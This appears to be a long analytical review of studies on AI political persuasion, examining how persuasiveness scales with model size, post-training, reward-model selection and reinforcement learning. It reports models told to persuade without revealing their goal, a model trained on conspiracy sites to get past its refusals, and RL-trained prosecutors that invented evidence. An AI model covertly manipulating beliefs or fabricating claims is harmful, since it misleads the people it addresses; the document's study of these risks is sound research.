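A logarithmic line rises without limit, so it can't support the argument that persuasiveness is about to level off. The journal version compares several curves that could. The researchers didn't preregister this analysis either.

The log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, fitted best. The table shows how far behind it the other curves were on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra adjustable parts. BIC penalises them more heavily here. The last column shows the average error in predicting a language model left out of the fit. Lower numbers are better throughout.

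| Curve | AIC behind the best | BIC behind the best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear (the preregistered line) | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.5 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve scores clearly better than the straight logarithmic line on AIC, but the two are nearly tied on BIC and have similar prediction errors. The choice between them hardly matters for model sizes within the experiment, but it matters a great deal for larger models. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. Extending the straight line, which was preregistered, gives 2.9 and 5.8 points instead. The researchers calculate that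 a power law would give up to about 5 points, and they note that a difference between 1 and 5 points can matter a lot in an election.

So the data only weakly support the choice of curve behind the forecast of a ceiling. The forecast also depends heavily on the two commercial models, the only ones in the experiment above 72 billion parameters. If they really have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest, the case for levelling off gets stronger, because a much larger increase in size would have produced the same modest gain. But if their developers' post-training made them less persuasive, the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to size. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because both models readily wrote every message the team asked for.

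Hackenburg and colleagues' later study of conversations offers a rough check, because it also had some British participants read a single 200-word message. GPT-4o's messages moved them by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, although the researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much computation to pretrain. A gain of 0.8 points is about what one would expect near a ceiling. However, the two figures come from separate experiments, and OpenAI had post-trained the models differently, so the comparison can't settle whether there is a ceiling.

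Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 12 points, averaged across issues, and say it could be higher for a model trained to persuade. Their participants were more liberal, more Democratic and more often female than the country as a whole, which could have raised or lowered the estimate without changing the shape of the curve.

If there is a ceiling, it may reflect how much any 200-word message from a stranger can persuade, rather than a limit of the models. No model significantly beat the human-written messages, which is consistent with this. But there were only ten of those messages, and their writers weren't trying to be as persuasive as possible, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive the best message could be. If the format is the limit, a better model could still be more persuasive with more space, and the researchers suggest that returns to scale may be greater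 in conversation.

The forecast is also limited to the effect of adding parameters to models like those of 2024 when they are given a one-line request and no information about the reader. A curve fitted to parameter counts can't predict how capability gains from better post-training or longer reasoning would affect persuasion.

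## Seventeen models hold conversations

A model in a conversation can answer a person's objections, which a 200-word message can't do. If larger models are better at this, conversation should give them more chance to be more persuasive than smaller ones. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on conversations with models. They released the results as a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published them that December.

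The University of Oxford reported nearly 77,000 British participants in *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). That figure (exactly 76,977) counts people once for every experiment they joined, and 42,357 different people took part.

### How the conversations worked

Each participant got one political position, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. After explaining their view in their own words, they chatted with a model and answered the same three questions again.

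The researchers instructed the model to win the person over to the position without revealing this goal. They also randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as presenting evidence, telling stories or listening before arguing. One strategy was simply to be as persuasive as possible. People had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. They earned nothing extra by staying longer, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

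Most of the control group also chatted with an AI model, but about something non-political, such as dogs or working from home. In the first experiment, a fifth of the control group read a non-political message instead. Having a non-political chat is a better comparison than doing nothing, because it largely rules out the possibility that people's answers shift just from spending a few minutes with a chatbot.

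The experiments covered 707 positions, but the main comparison of model sizes used only ten. The researchers chose those ten from opinion polls for moderate public support and a balance of left and right. They used the other 697 mostly to test commercial models and ways of making models more persuasive.

### Conversation against a single message

Some participants read one 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than its messages, which had an effect of 6.1 points. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points on top of 6.9. The paper reports these gains as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The 52% is right, but the 41% looks too low, because 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

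*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a different result in the United States. Messages designed to make people think through an issue by interacting were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three points.

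The advantage of conversation may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after the first experiment. The effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. The later estimates are imprecise, so a gap of a point or more could remain.

It also isn't clear why conversation works better at first. Seven turns probably give people more to read than 200 words do, so the gain might come from more argument rather than from the model answering their objections.

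### Ten models with the same post-training

The researchers tested 17 models that had not been trained to persuade. They post-trained ten of these themselves, starting from seven base models in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family and three in Meta's Llama 3 family. They trained all ten on the same 100,000 general conversations, with refusals removed. The models learned only by imitating these conversations, so this stage of training did not reward persuasion or human approval.

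The other seven models came with their developers' own post-training. They were two Qwen chat models, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. The researchers estimate that Grok 3 took about 64,000 times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest Qwen model.

The researchers estimated each model's persuasive effect relative to the control group in the same experiment. They then fitted a straight line relating these effects to the logarithm of computation, with a separate intercept for each experiment.

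| Models | Added effect per tenfold increase in computation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten with the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven with their developers' post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

These figures are the same in the preprint and in the manuscript that *Science* accepted. The researchers preregistered only the analysis of all 17 models, but the estimate for the ten with the same post-training is the most informative about scale, because differences in post-training can't explain it. The table below shows those ten models in the first experiment, where everyone discussed a position from the same set of ten.

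| Model | Computation relative to the smallest | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7 billion | 23 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 1.5, 14 billion | 47 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 100 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 1.5, 32 billion | 107 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 875 | 8.0 |
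| Llama 3, 405 billion | 5,060 | 8.7 |

Most of these effects have a margin of error of about one point either way, so small reversals between models of similar size mean little. The overall rise with size is still clear, from a model with half a billion parameters that barely moved anyone to the largest, which moved people by almost nine points.

Early increases in computation seem to have had more effect than later ones, even on a logarithmic scale. Going from the smallest model to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen took 23 times the computation and added 4.2 points, or about 3.1 points per tenfold increase. Going from there to the largest Llama took another 217 times and added 3.3 points, or about 1.4 per tenfold increase. A curve predicted these ten models somewhat better than a straight line, by just under two standard errors, but the researchers kept the straight line because the improvement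 wasn't statistically significant. With ten models, that is a reasonable way to describe the average slope, but it is a weak basis for assuming that the slope stays the same for the largest models.

Basic competence may explain part of the early rise, as it did for single messages. A very small model can give replies that don't fit the conversation or that argue for the wrong side. More than 10% of the people assigned to the smallest Qwen model quit before the final questions, compared with about 3% of those assigned to GPT-4o. Uneven dropout could distort the results, but the slope was still 1.83 when the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

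There is no sign that scale matters more in conversation than in single messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested it might in their single-message study. Persuasion rose 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters with single messages, and 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation with conversations. The two increases in scale are roughly comparable, since ten times the parameters means ten times the computation if the amount of training text stays the same. The smaller gain in conversation may not reflect a real difference, because the intervals overlap and the studies used different countries and issues.

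The largest Llama was trained with about as much computation as GPT-4o, according to the estimate the researchers used. In the first experiment, it shifted people's views by 8.7 points after post-training only on general conversations. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with all of OpenAI's post-training, shifted them by 8.4 points. Rewards for human approval were evidently not necessary to reach that level of persuasion.

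### Why the developers' models are hard to compare

Among the seven models with their developers' post-training, scale had no clear relation to persuasion.

| Model | Estimated computation relative to the smallest Qwen | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 chat, 72 billion parameters | 180 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 chat, 110 billion | 275 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 360 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 5,300 | 8.4 to 8.6 |
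| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 5,300 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29,000 | 10.5 to 11.4 |
| Grok 3 | 64,000 | 9.1 |

(The ranges are for models that appeared in more than one experiment.)

As with Anthropic's Claude models, size and post-training vary together here, so their effects are confounded. A large model could be more persuasive because it was post-trained well rather than because of its size, and poor post-training could hide a real benefit of scale.

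The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model appears in both groups, and it shows how much post-training can matter. It moved people by 6.3 points with the researchers' general post-training and by 8.7 with Alibaba's. The base model, the ten positions and the pool of participants were the same, so the extra 2.4 points must come from the post-training, apart from chance variation of perhaps a point and a half either way. Alibaba's version is also the smallest of the seven models by computation, so its higher score flattens the trend line across them, even if scale helps just as much.

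The horizontal axis is also uncertain. OpenAI and xAI don't publish how much computation they use, so most of these figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The figure for GPT-4.5 is rougher still, because the researchers multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, a ratio industry insiders had suggested. The figures for GPT-4o in the main table and the supplement differ by a factor of four. Errors like these tend to flatten a fitted line.

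Confounding and bad estimates may not fully explain the flatter line, because all seven models are fairly large. If returns shrink as models grow, the line should be flatter among large models even with perfect data. The interval from −1.18 to 1.85 includes no benefit from scale and, just barely, the same benefit as in the other group. In a joint analysis comparing the two slopes directly, the developers' models gained 1.39 points less per tenfold increase, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72. (The difference was 1.41 in Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, and none of the other scale estimates here changed.) So the slope is probably flatter among developers' models, but these data can't show how much of that is due to scale.

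### Two versions of GPT-4o

The strongest evidence that ordinary post-training matters comes from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which researchers believe are much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the gap between the two versions at 3.50 points. To express this as an increase in scale, divide it by the overall slope:

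3.50 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold increases, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160

By this estimate, the newer version gained as much as a model would from 160 times as much pretraining computation. The comparison illustrates that post-training can matter a great deal, but the number itself is fragile.

| Gap between versions (points) | Slope | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 1.59, all 17 models | 160 times |
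| 3.50 | 1.07, low end of its interval | 1,900 times |
| 3.50 | 2.13, high end of its interval | 44 times |
| 3.50 | 1.83, same post-training | 82 times |
| 3.50 | 0.32, developers' post-training | 87 billion times |
| 3.15 | 1.59, all 17 models | 96 times |

The row with 87 billion is absurd because it comes from dividing by a slope that might be zero. But GPT-4o is one of the developers' models, so there is no obviously correct slope to use instead.

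The last row uses a different gap. The 3.50-point figure includes conversations in which a separate model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Without those conversations, the newer version led by 3.15 points. The difference affects a claim by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research. The institute wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that the gap exceeded what the researchers' models predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. That prediction is 3.19 points, so the claim holds for the pooled gap of 3.50 points but narrowly fails for the gap of 3.15 points between the two versions as OpenAI released them.

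These results don't predict how persuasive future models will be. Using 160 times as much computation as today's largest models would go far beyond anything in the experiments, and the line may well flatten before then. The gap between the two versions is a poor guide to the typical effect of an update because the pair includes the most persuasive of the 17 models. Another round of post-training could just as well make a model less persuasive. It is also an assumption, though a plausible one, that the two versions are the same size.

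### How scale can help without being the main driver

The UK AI Security Institute has described the same results in two ways that seem to conflict. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it distinguishes the models with uniform post-training from the developers' own models, then writes, "In both cases, the persuasiveness of conversational AI increases with model scale."

For the developers' models, this claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Their fitted line slopes upwards by 0.32 points per tenfold increase, but the interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85, so the true slope could be downward. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves reported no reliable positive association in this group. It would be more careful to claim an increase only for the ten models with uniform post-training and leave the question open for the other seven.

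Yet the same section of the trends report says that post-training increases persuasiveness more than size does, and the institute's post about the study has the heading "Post-training matters more than model scale". The ten uniformly trained models show that larger models persuade better when nothing else changes, but post-training seems a likelier source of the next few points of persuasion. The researchers put the persuasive effect of a current frontier model at 10.6 points and predict that ten times the computation would raise it by 1.59. OpenAI got about twice that increase from GPT-4o in seven months, apparently without a bigger model.

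Whether scale or post-training is the main driver depends on how much of each you compare. The largest of the ten models beat the smallest by 7.5 points, more than double the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, so scale made the bigger difference over the range of models people have already built. At the frontier, another tenfold increase in scale is very expensive, and changes in post-training may be the cheaper way to gain a few points. Hackenburg and colleagues softened their wording on this. They introduced the finding in the preprint's abstract with "Contrary to popular concerns", but dropped that phrase from the accepted manuscript and reported in the new abstract only that scale and personalisation had smaller effects.

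"Post-training" also covers two different things here. One is the general tuning that companies do to make a better assistant, which is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o and between the two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The other is the training that Hackenburg and colleagues designed to make models more persuasive. The institute cites both as evidence that post-training matters more than scale. They have opposite implications for a developer who wants to avoid building a persuasive model, because the developer can leave out the persuasion training but not the general tuning.

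## How much targeted training adds

A developer who doesn't want a persuasive assistant can leave out persuasion training, so it matters how much less persuasive that would make the model. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this in their second conversation experiment, with 27,605 people in March and April 2025. They tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, only on general conversations. When told to persuade, the smaller model shifted people's views by 5.9 points and the larger one by 7.6.

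The researchers then trained the two models to persuade, using two methods. The better method raised their persuasive effects to 9.0 and 9.8 points. About two-thirds of the smaller model's final effect and nearly four-fifths of the larger model's therefore existed before this training.

### Imitating successful conversations

One method was supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations from the researchers' first experiment. They excluded every model whose conversations had changed people's opinions less than a single message from GPT-4o did. Some people are easier to persuade than others, and opinions on some issues are easier to change. To account for this, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue, and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations after which people's opinions were furthest above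 the prediction.

Both Llama models were trained on the remaining 9,000 or so conversations, in three passes, to produce similar ones. This added 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69).

A likely reason is that one person's change of opinion is poor evidence of how good the conversation was. The standard errors imply that final opinions varied by roughly 15 points even after adjusting for initial opinions. If the quality of the model's arguments varies by only 3 points, most of the conversations in the top quarter by outcome would be there by luck, and that quarter would be only about 0.7 points better than average in quality. A model that learned to imitate those conversations perfectly would gain no more than that.

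### Picking the best of 12 replies

The other method used a reward model, in three steps:

1. The researchers cut 56,283 conversations from the first experiment into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these to predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end of the conversation. To keep it from fitting noise, they also had it predict other things, such as the person's next reply.
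3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies to each message. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Targeted training raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by 2.32 points on average (interval 1.89 to 2.75). The table shows each model's effect.

| Model | General tuning only | Plus fine-tuning | Plus selection | Plus both |
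|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Selection helped the commercial models much less. It made no difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the second experiment (−0.08 points). In the third experiment, which included Grok 3 and a newer GPT-4o and used 20 candidates per turn, it added 0.80 points. The weighted average gain is 0.63 points. Without selection, these models had an effect of 9.8 points, about 94% of the total with selection.

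### What the 51% compares

The study's headline figure is that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This matches a single comparison in the table, between the 8-billion-parameter Llama with selection (8.97 points before rounding) and without it (5.93), a gain of about 3 points on a low starting figure. Selection raised the larger Llama's effect by 28%, the average for the two Llamas by 32% and the average for the commercial models by about 6%.

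The 51% figure is on the high side even for the small model. Applying selection to the fine-tuned version of that model raised the effect by 35%.

The University of Oxford credited the 51% to targeted post-training "including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling". It also quoted lead author Kobi Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive" as huge proprietary ones. But fine-tuning raised the small model only to 6.7 points. The small model matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 8.6 points, only when the reward model chose its replies.

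That reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model needed a frontier model to score 12 drafts at every turn. It also depended on tens of thousands of conversations with paid volunteers. Someone with only a laptop and an open model couldn't reproduce this, though they might be able to with a smaller reward model, which the researchers did not test.

### New skill, or better use of an old one

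Selection does not change the persuading model. The model's general training and instructions produced every reply that participants saw, and it might have sent any of them without selection.

Selection helps more when the candidates differ more in persuasiveness. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 only 1.9. Selection adds less if the reward model ranks the candidates imperfectly, and nothing if they are all equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models benefited so little because their post-training may make their replies more alike. They also think selection could add more than it did here, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same assigned strategy.

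The effect of prompting is another reason to think that models already had the ability before targeted training. With no extra training, models told to lead with facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Selection added almost exactly the same amount to the Llama models.

Selecting the best reply at each turn can produce conversations that the model would almost never have on its own, even though no single reply is unusual. If one of 12 candidates is best at each turn, a model choosing at random would pick the best one seven times in a row about once in 36 million conversations. The fact that a model could already write something is therefore less reassuring for a whole conversation than for a single reply.

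The combined system also includes a reward model, which was trained on data about changes of opinion to predict which replies tend to change British people's minds. This is targeted training. The persuading model could already write such replies, but the system's ability to pick them out was partly new. Without the reward model, the Llama models drop to an average of 7.3 points.

It isn't clear why the reward model scored some replies higher than others. Selecting the higher-scoring replies added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation. Across the different prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. If the same rate applies here, the extra claims explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, whereas fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points without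 making the models noticeably more persuasive.

### What the gain is worth in computation

The overall slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation can convert these gains too, as it did the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o:

2.32 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 1.46, and 10^1.46 ≈ 29

So selection increased the persuasiveness of the Llama models by the amount expected from using about 29 times as much computation. The table shows the other gains converted in the same way.

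| Change | Gain (points) | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, Llama models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Instruction to lead with facts | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Selection, commercial models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.5 times |

Like the estimate for GPT-4o, these figures depend heavily on the slope. The slope for the ten models with identical post-training, 1.83, is arguably a better match for the Llama models and gives 19 times instead of 29. Across the interval around 1.59, the figure ranges from 12 to about 150 times.

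The larger Llama took about 50 times as much computation to pretrain as the smaller one and, without persuasion training, was 1.7 points more persuasive. With selection, the smaller model overtook the larger one, 9.0 points to 7.6.

Selection requires generating and scoring at least 12 candidate replies for each one the model gives, whereas pretraining happens only once. It also doesn't replace scale, since the larger Llama gained from it too. The larger model gained 2.1 points and the small model 3.0, but that difference is within chance variation.

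### A trial in which GPT-4 did not persuade

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, report nearly the reverse pattern. Fine-tuning worked in their experiment, while GPT-4 without it seemed not to persuade anyone. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Everyone rated ten positions, such as keeping the penny in circulation, then read a text on each one and rated the positions again.

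Three groups read texts by versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers first trained the model on web pages promoting conspiracy theories to make it compliant, because even a version modified to refuse less still turned down requests to make a text more persuasive. They then fine-tuned it on the arguments that Anthropic had published with its 2024 study. Finally, they applied preference optimisation to pairs of arguments for the same claim, to make the model more likely to write the kind that shifted readers' opinions more.

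| What people read | People | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral sentence per issue | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The changes are in units of the study's rating scale. The researchers compared groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Persuasive fine-tuning improved on conspiracy training by d = 0.30, usually considered a small to moderate effect. Preference optimisation added only d = 0.03.

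#### Why fine-tuning worked here

The gain of 0.30 is relative to a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. No group read texts that the Llama model wrote before that stage, so the trial can't show what persuasive fine-tuning adds to an ordinary assistant. Part of the gain may come from the model relearning how to write a short, orderly argument. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that were already competent at conversation and so had less to relearn.

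The result for preference optimisation doesn't rule out a useful gain, because with about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for d runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. The training pairs also gave a weak signal. They came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning data, and the researchers ranked them by individual readers' changes of opinion, which are very noisy.

#### Is this evidence against emergence?

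GPT-4 did no better than the neutral sentences (d = −0.01), although it had a persuasive prompt and a profile of each reader. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that persuasiveness comes with general capability. A much smaller model with targeted training moved people three times as far.

Neither the single-text format nor the age of the model explains the trial's result. Reading a single text usually persuades people less than having a conversation, but GPT-3's messages had already shifted opinions on policy in that format. GPT-4 was first released in 2023, which limits what we can learn from the trial about current models, but the even older GPT-3.5 moved people by more than 8 points in the British conversations.

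The control texts may explain part of it. They were neutral in that they offered no arguments, but each one asserted the position, for example that the penny should stay in circulation. The instructions also introduced it as an "argument snippet" to read carefully for at least 45 seconds. People in this group moved towards the position by clearly more than chance would produce. GPT-4 therefore had to outperform a bare assertion and any pressure readers felt to agree with it. The trained Llama models outperformed the same control, though, so the control texts can't fully explain the result.

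After the conspiracy stage, and before any persuasive fine-tuning, the Llama model moved people almost twice as far as GPT-4 did, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The Llama model is far less capable, so it is unlikely to have been the better writer. It may have taken a side more readily because the researchers had trained it to overcome its reluctance. If GPT-4 hedged, the trial partly measured how readily the models argued rather than how well.

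The effects also depended on people's initial attitudes, so GPT-4 may have persuaded some groups even though the overall averages don't show it. The follow-up analysis doesn't settle this, because its estimates are hard to reconcile with those averages. Dalmiere and colleagues estimate the gap between GPT-4 and the neutral text at 0.10 to 0.15 for people with low, medium and high initial agreement, but the overall averages differ by less than 0.002.

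None of this fully explains the result, which remains weak evidence against emergence. It suggests that a capable model won't necessarily persuade whenever someone asks it to. The evidence is weak because it comes from 164 readers of GPT-4's texts in a non-preregistered study, and because several much larger experiments found that general-purpose models do persuade.

### Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners

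Reinforcement learning could go further than selection. The model makes several attempts, training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the next round starts from the changed model. After many rounds, the model can write replies it would almost never have written at the start, so reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for new skill.

Targeted training also takes many conversations, which is expensive with human volunteers. In the recent work on small models, the models tried to persuade another language model instead. The three studies below used different measures, so their scores aren't comparable.

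Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a model for moving a listener along a seven-point scale of agreement. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used everyday scenarios such as medical and financial advice. They rewarded the model both for the final decision and for making the listener more receptive along the way.

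| Study | Trained model | Persuaded model | Measure | Without this training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Shift on a 1–7 scale | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Wei, Desai and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Rise in belief in guilt, from 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wei, Desai and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Rise in belief in guilt, from 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
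| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | Listener fully accepts | 25.8% (best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5) | 52.5% |

The gains from training are large, but the studies disagree about whether it can make up for a lack of general capability. Cheng and You's small trained model reached 0.38 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model without that training, reached 1.27 against the same listener. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, however, a trained model with 4 billion parameters got full acceptance twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5.

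The simulated listener may explain much of that success. Liu and colleagues gave it a fixed decision procedure that checks whether the persuader has made a concrete request before checking whether the listener's concerns have been met. The trained model learned to open with questions, then propose a detailed plan and ask for a commitment. The procedure rewards this approach, though a good salesperson might also use it. The trained model still did better than the untrained ones when other models played the listener, but those tests used the same kind of scenario.

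The choice of listener can matter more than the training. Before training, the small model in Cheng and You's study moved one listener by 0.21 points and another, Mistral 7B, by 1.34. Forty-five people judged whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, but nobody measured whether the trained model could change their own opinions.

Training against a model can also teach tactics that work less well on people. The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence provided, but after 100 rounds of training against a stubborn juror, they invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. Invented claims tended to go with larger shifts in belief. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar tactic on people by telling the large Llama to use made-up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Its effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary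 instruction to use facts, and the difference was not statistically significant.

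## Whether the most capable models are the most persuasive

If persuasiveness comes with general capability, the models that do best on tests of knowledge and reasoning should also be the most persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven commercial models from four developers, using campaign advertisements as the benchmark. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants.

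### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The first experiment, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued either for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Others watched a campaign advertisement on the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

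Afterwards, everyone rated the policy on a five-point scale. The main measure was the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, so an effect of 20 percentage points means 20 more people in every 100 took that side than in the control group. These figures aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

On tuition, the chatbots had an average effect of 20.3 points and the 43-second advertisement had an effect of 13.5, a difference far too large to be chance. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an earlier experiment, in which the advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points, and reweighted its participants to resemble the new ones. Reweighting lowered the advertisement's effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. It also halved the standard error, which is odd because reweighting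 usually makes an estimate less precise. The chatbots' effect was also larger than the original 9.7 points, but only by a little over two standard errors.

A chat lasts several minutes, so even the cleaner result on tuition compares two formats as campaigns might use them. It doesn't show that a chatbot argues better than the people who made the advertisement.

### Four newer models

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no advertisement. Each chatbot argued against the view the participant already held. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

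| Model | Both issues (points) | Minimum wage (points) | Minimum wage, average shift on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 16.7 (1.4) | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 14.5 (1.4) | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 13.6 (1.4) | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 10.7 (1.4) | 0.45 |

The large standard errors in the first column mostly reflect differences between topics, so they don't rule out ranking the models. Claude's effect ranged from 7.1 points when it argued against lower tuition fees to 31.4 when it argued for them. In the minimum wage figures, which allow a better comparison, Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is about three times its standard error, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

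In Chen and colleagues' study, Grok had the smallest effect on both issues, whichever side it argued. They describe the ranking as stable, but the order of the other three models depends on the measure. On the five-point scale, GPT-5 was the most persuasive on the minimum wage.

The dates for the Gemini result also conflict. Chen and colleagues say the experiment took place in early November, but a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the preview of Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November. Either the experiment ran later than they reported or the volunteers talked to a different version.

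### The ranking and general benchmarks

General test scores don't predict this order well. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 50.7% for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. That was about double the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier, but Grok was the least persuasive model. They also cite the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which reported that Gemini 3 made the largest jump in general performance since o3, but Gemini came third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first, was best known for coding and operating computers.

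This is weak evidence against a link, because it covers only four models and no single test ranks them all. Grok's score comes from xAI and may not be for the configuration the volunteers talked to. A model that does better with more time to think may also gain little in a chat that ends after 500 seconds.

Only one conversation in the second experiment contained a refusal, so refusals can't explain the ranking, but differences in post-training might. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, xAI's Grok 3 was the largest model by estimated computation but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Two research teams have now found xAI's models less persuasive than expected from their size or test scores, which suggests that the cause is something in how the company trains them.

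### Did capability drive the improvement?

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which did slightly better on the five-point scale. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude, from a comparison with older models, that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness.

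The prompts changed between the two papers as well as the models. The older prompts drew on training material for door-to-door canvassers and included instructions to use simple language, listen and build rapport. The newer ones contained either a simple request to persuade or an instruction to use information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, while the chatbots of August 2025 wrote 614. Length can't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-5 wrote nearly 1,100 words in the second experiment and did no better than Claude with 769. But longer conversations under different prompts could still account for part of it.

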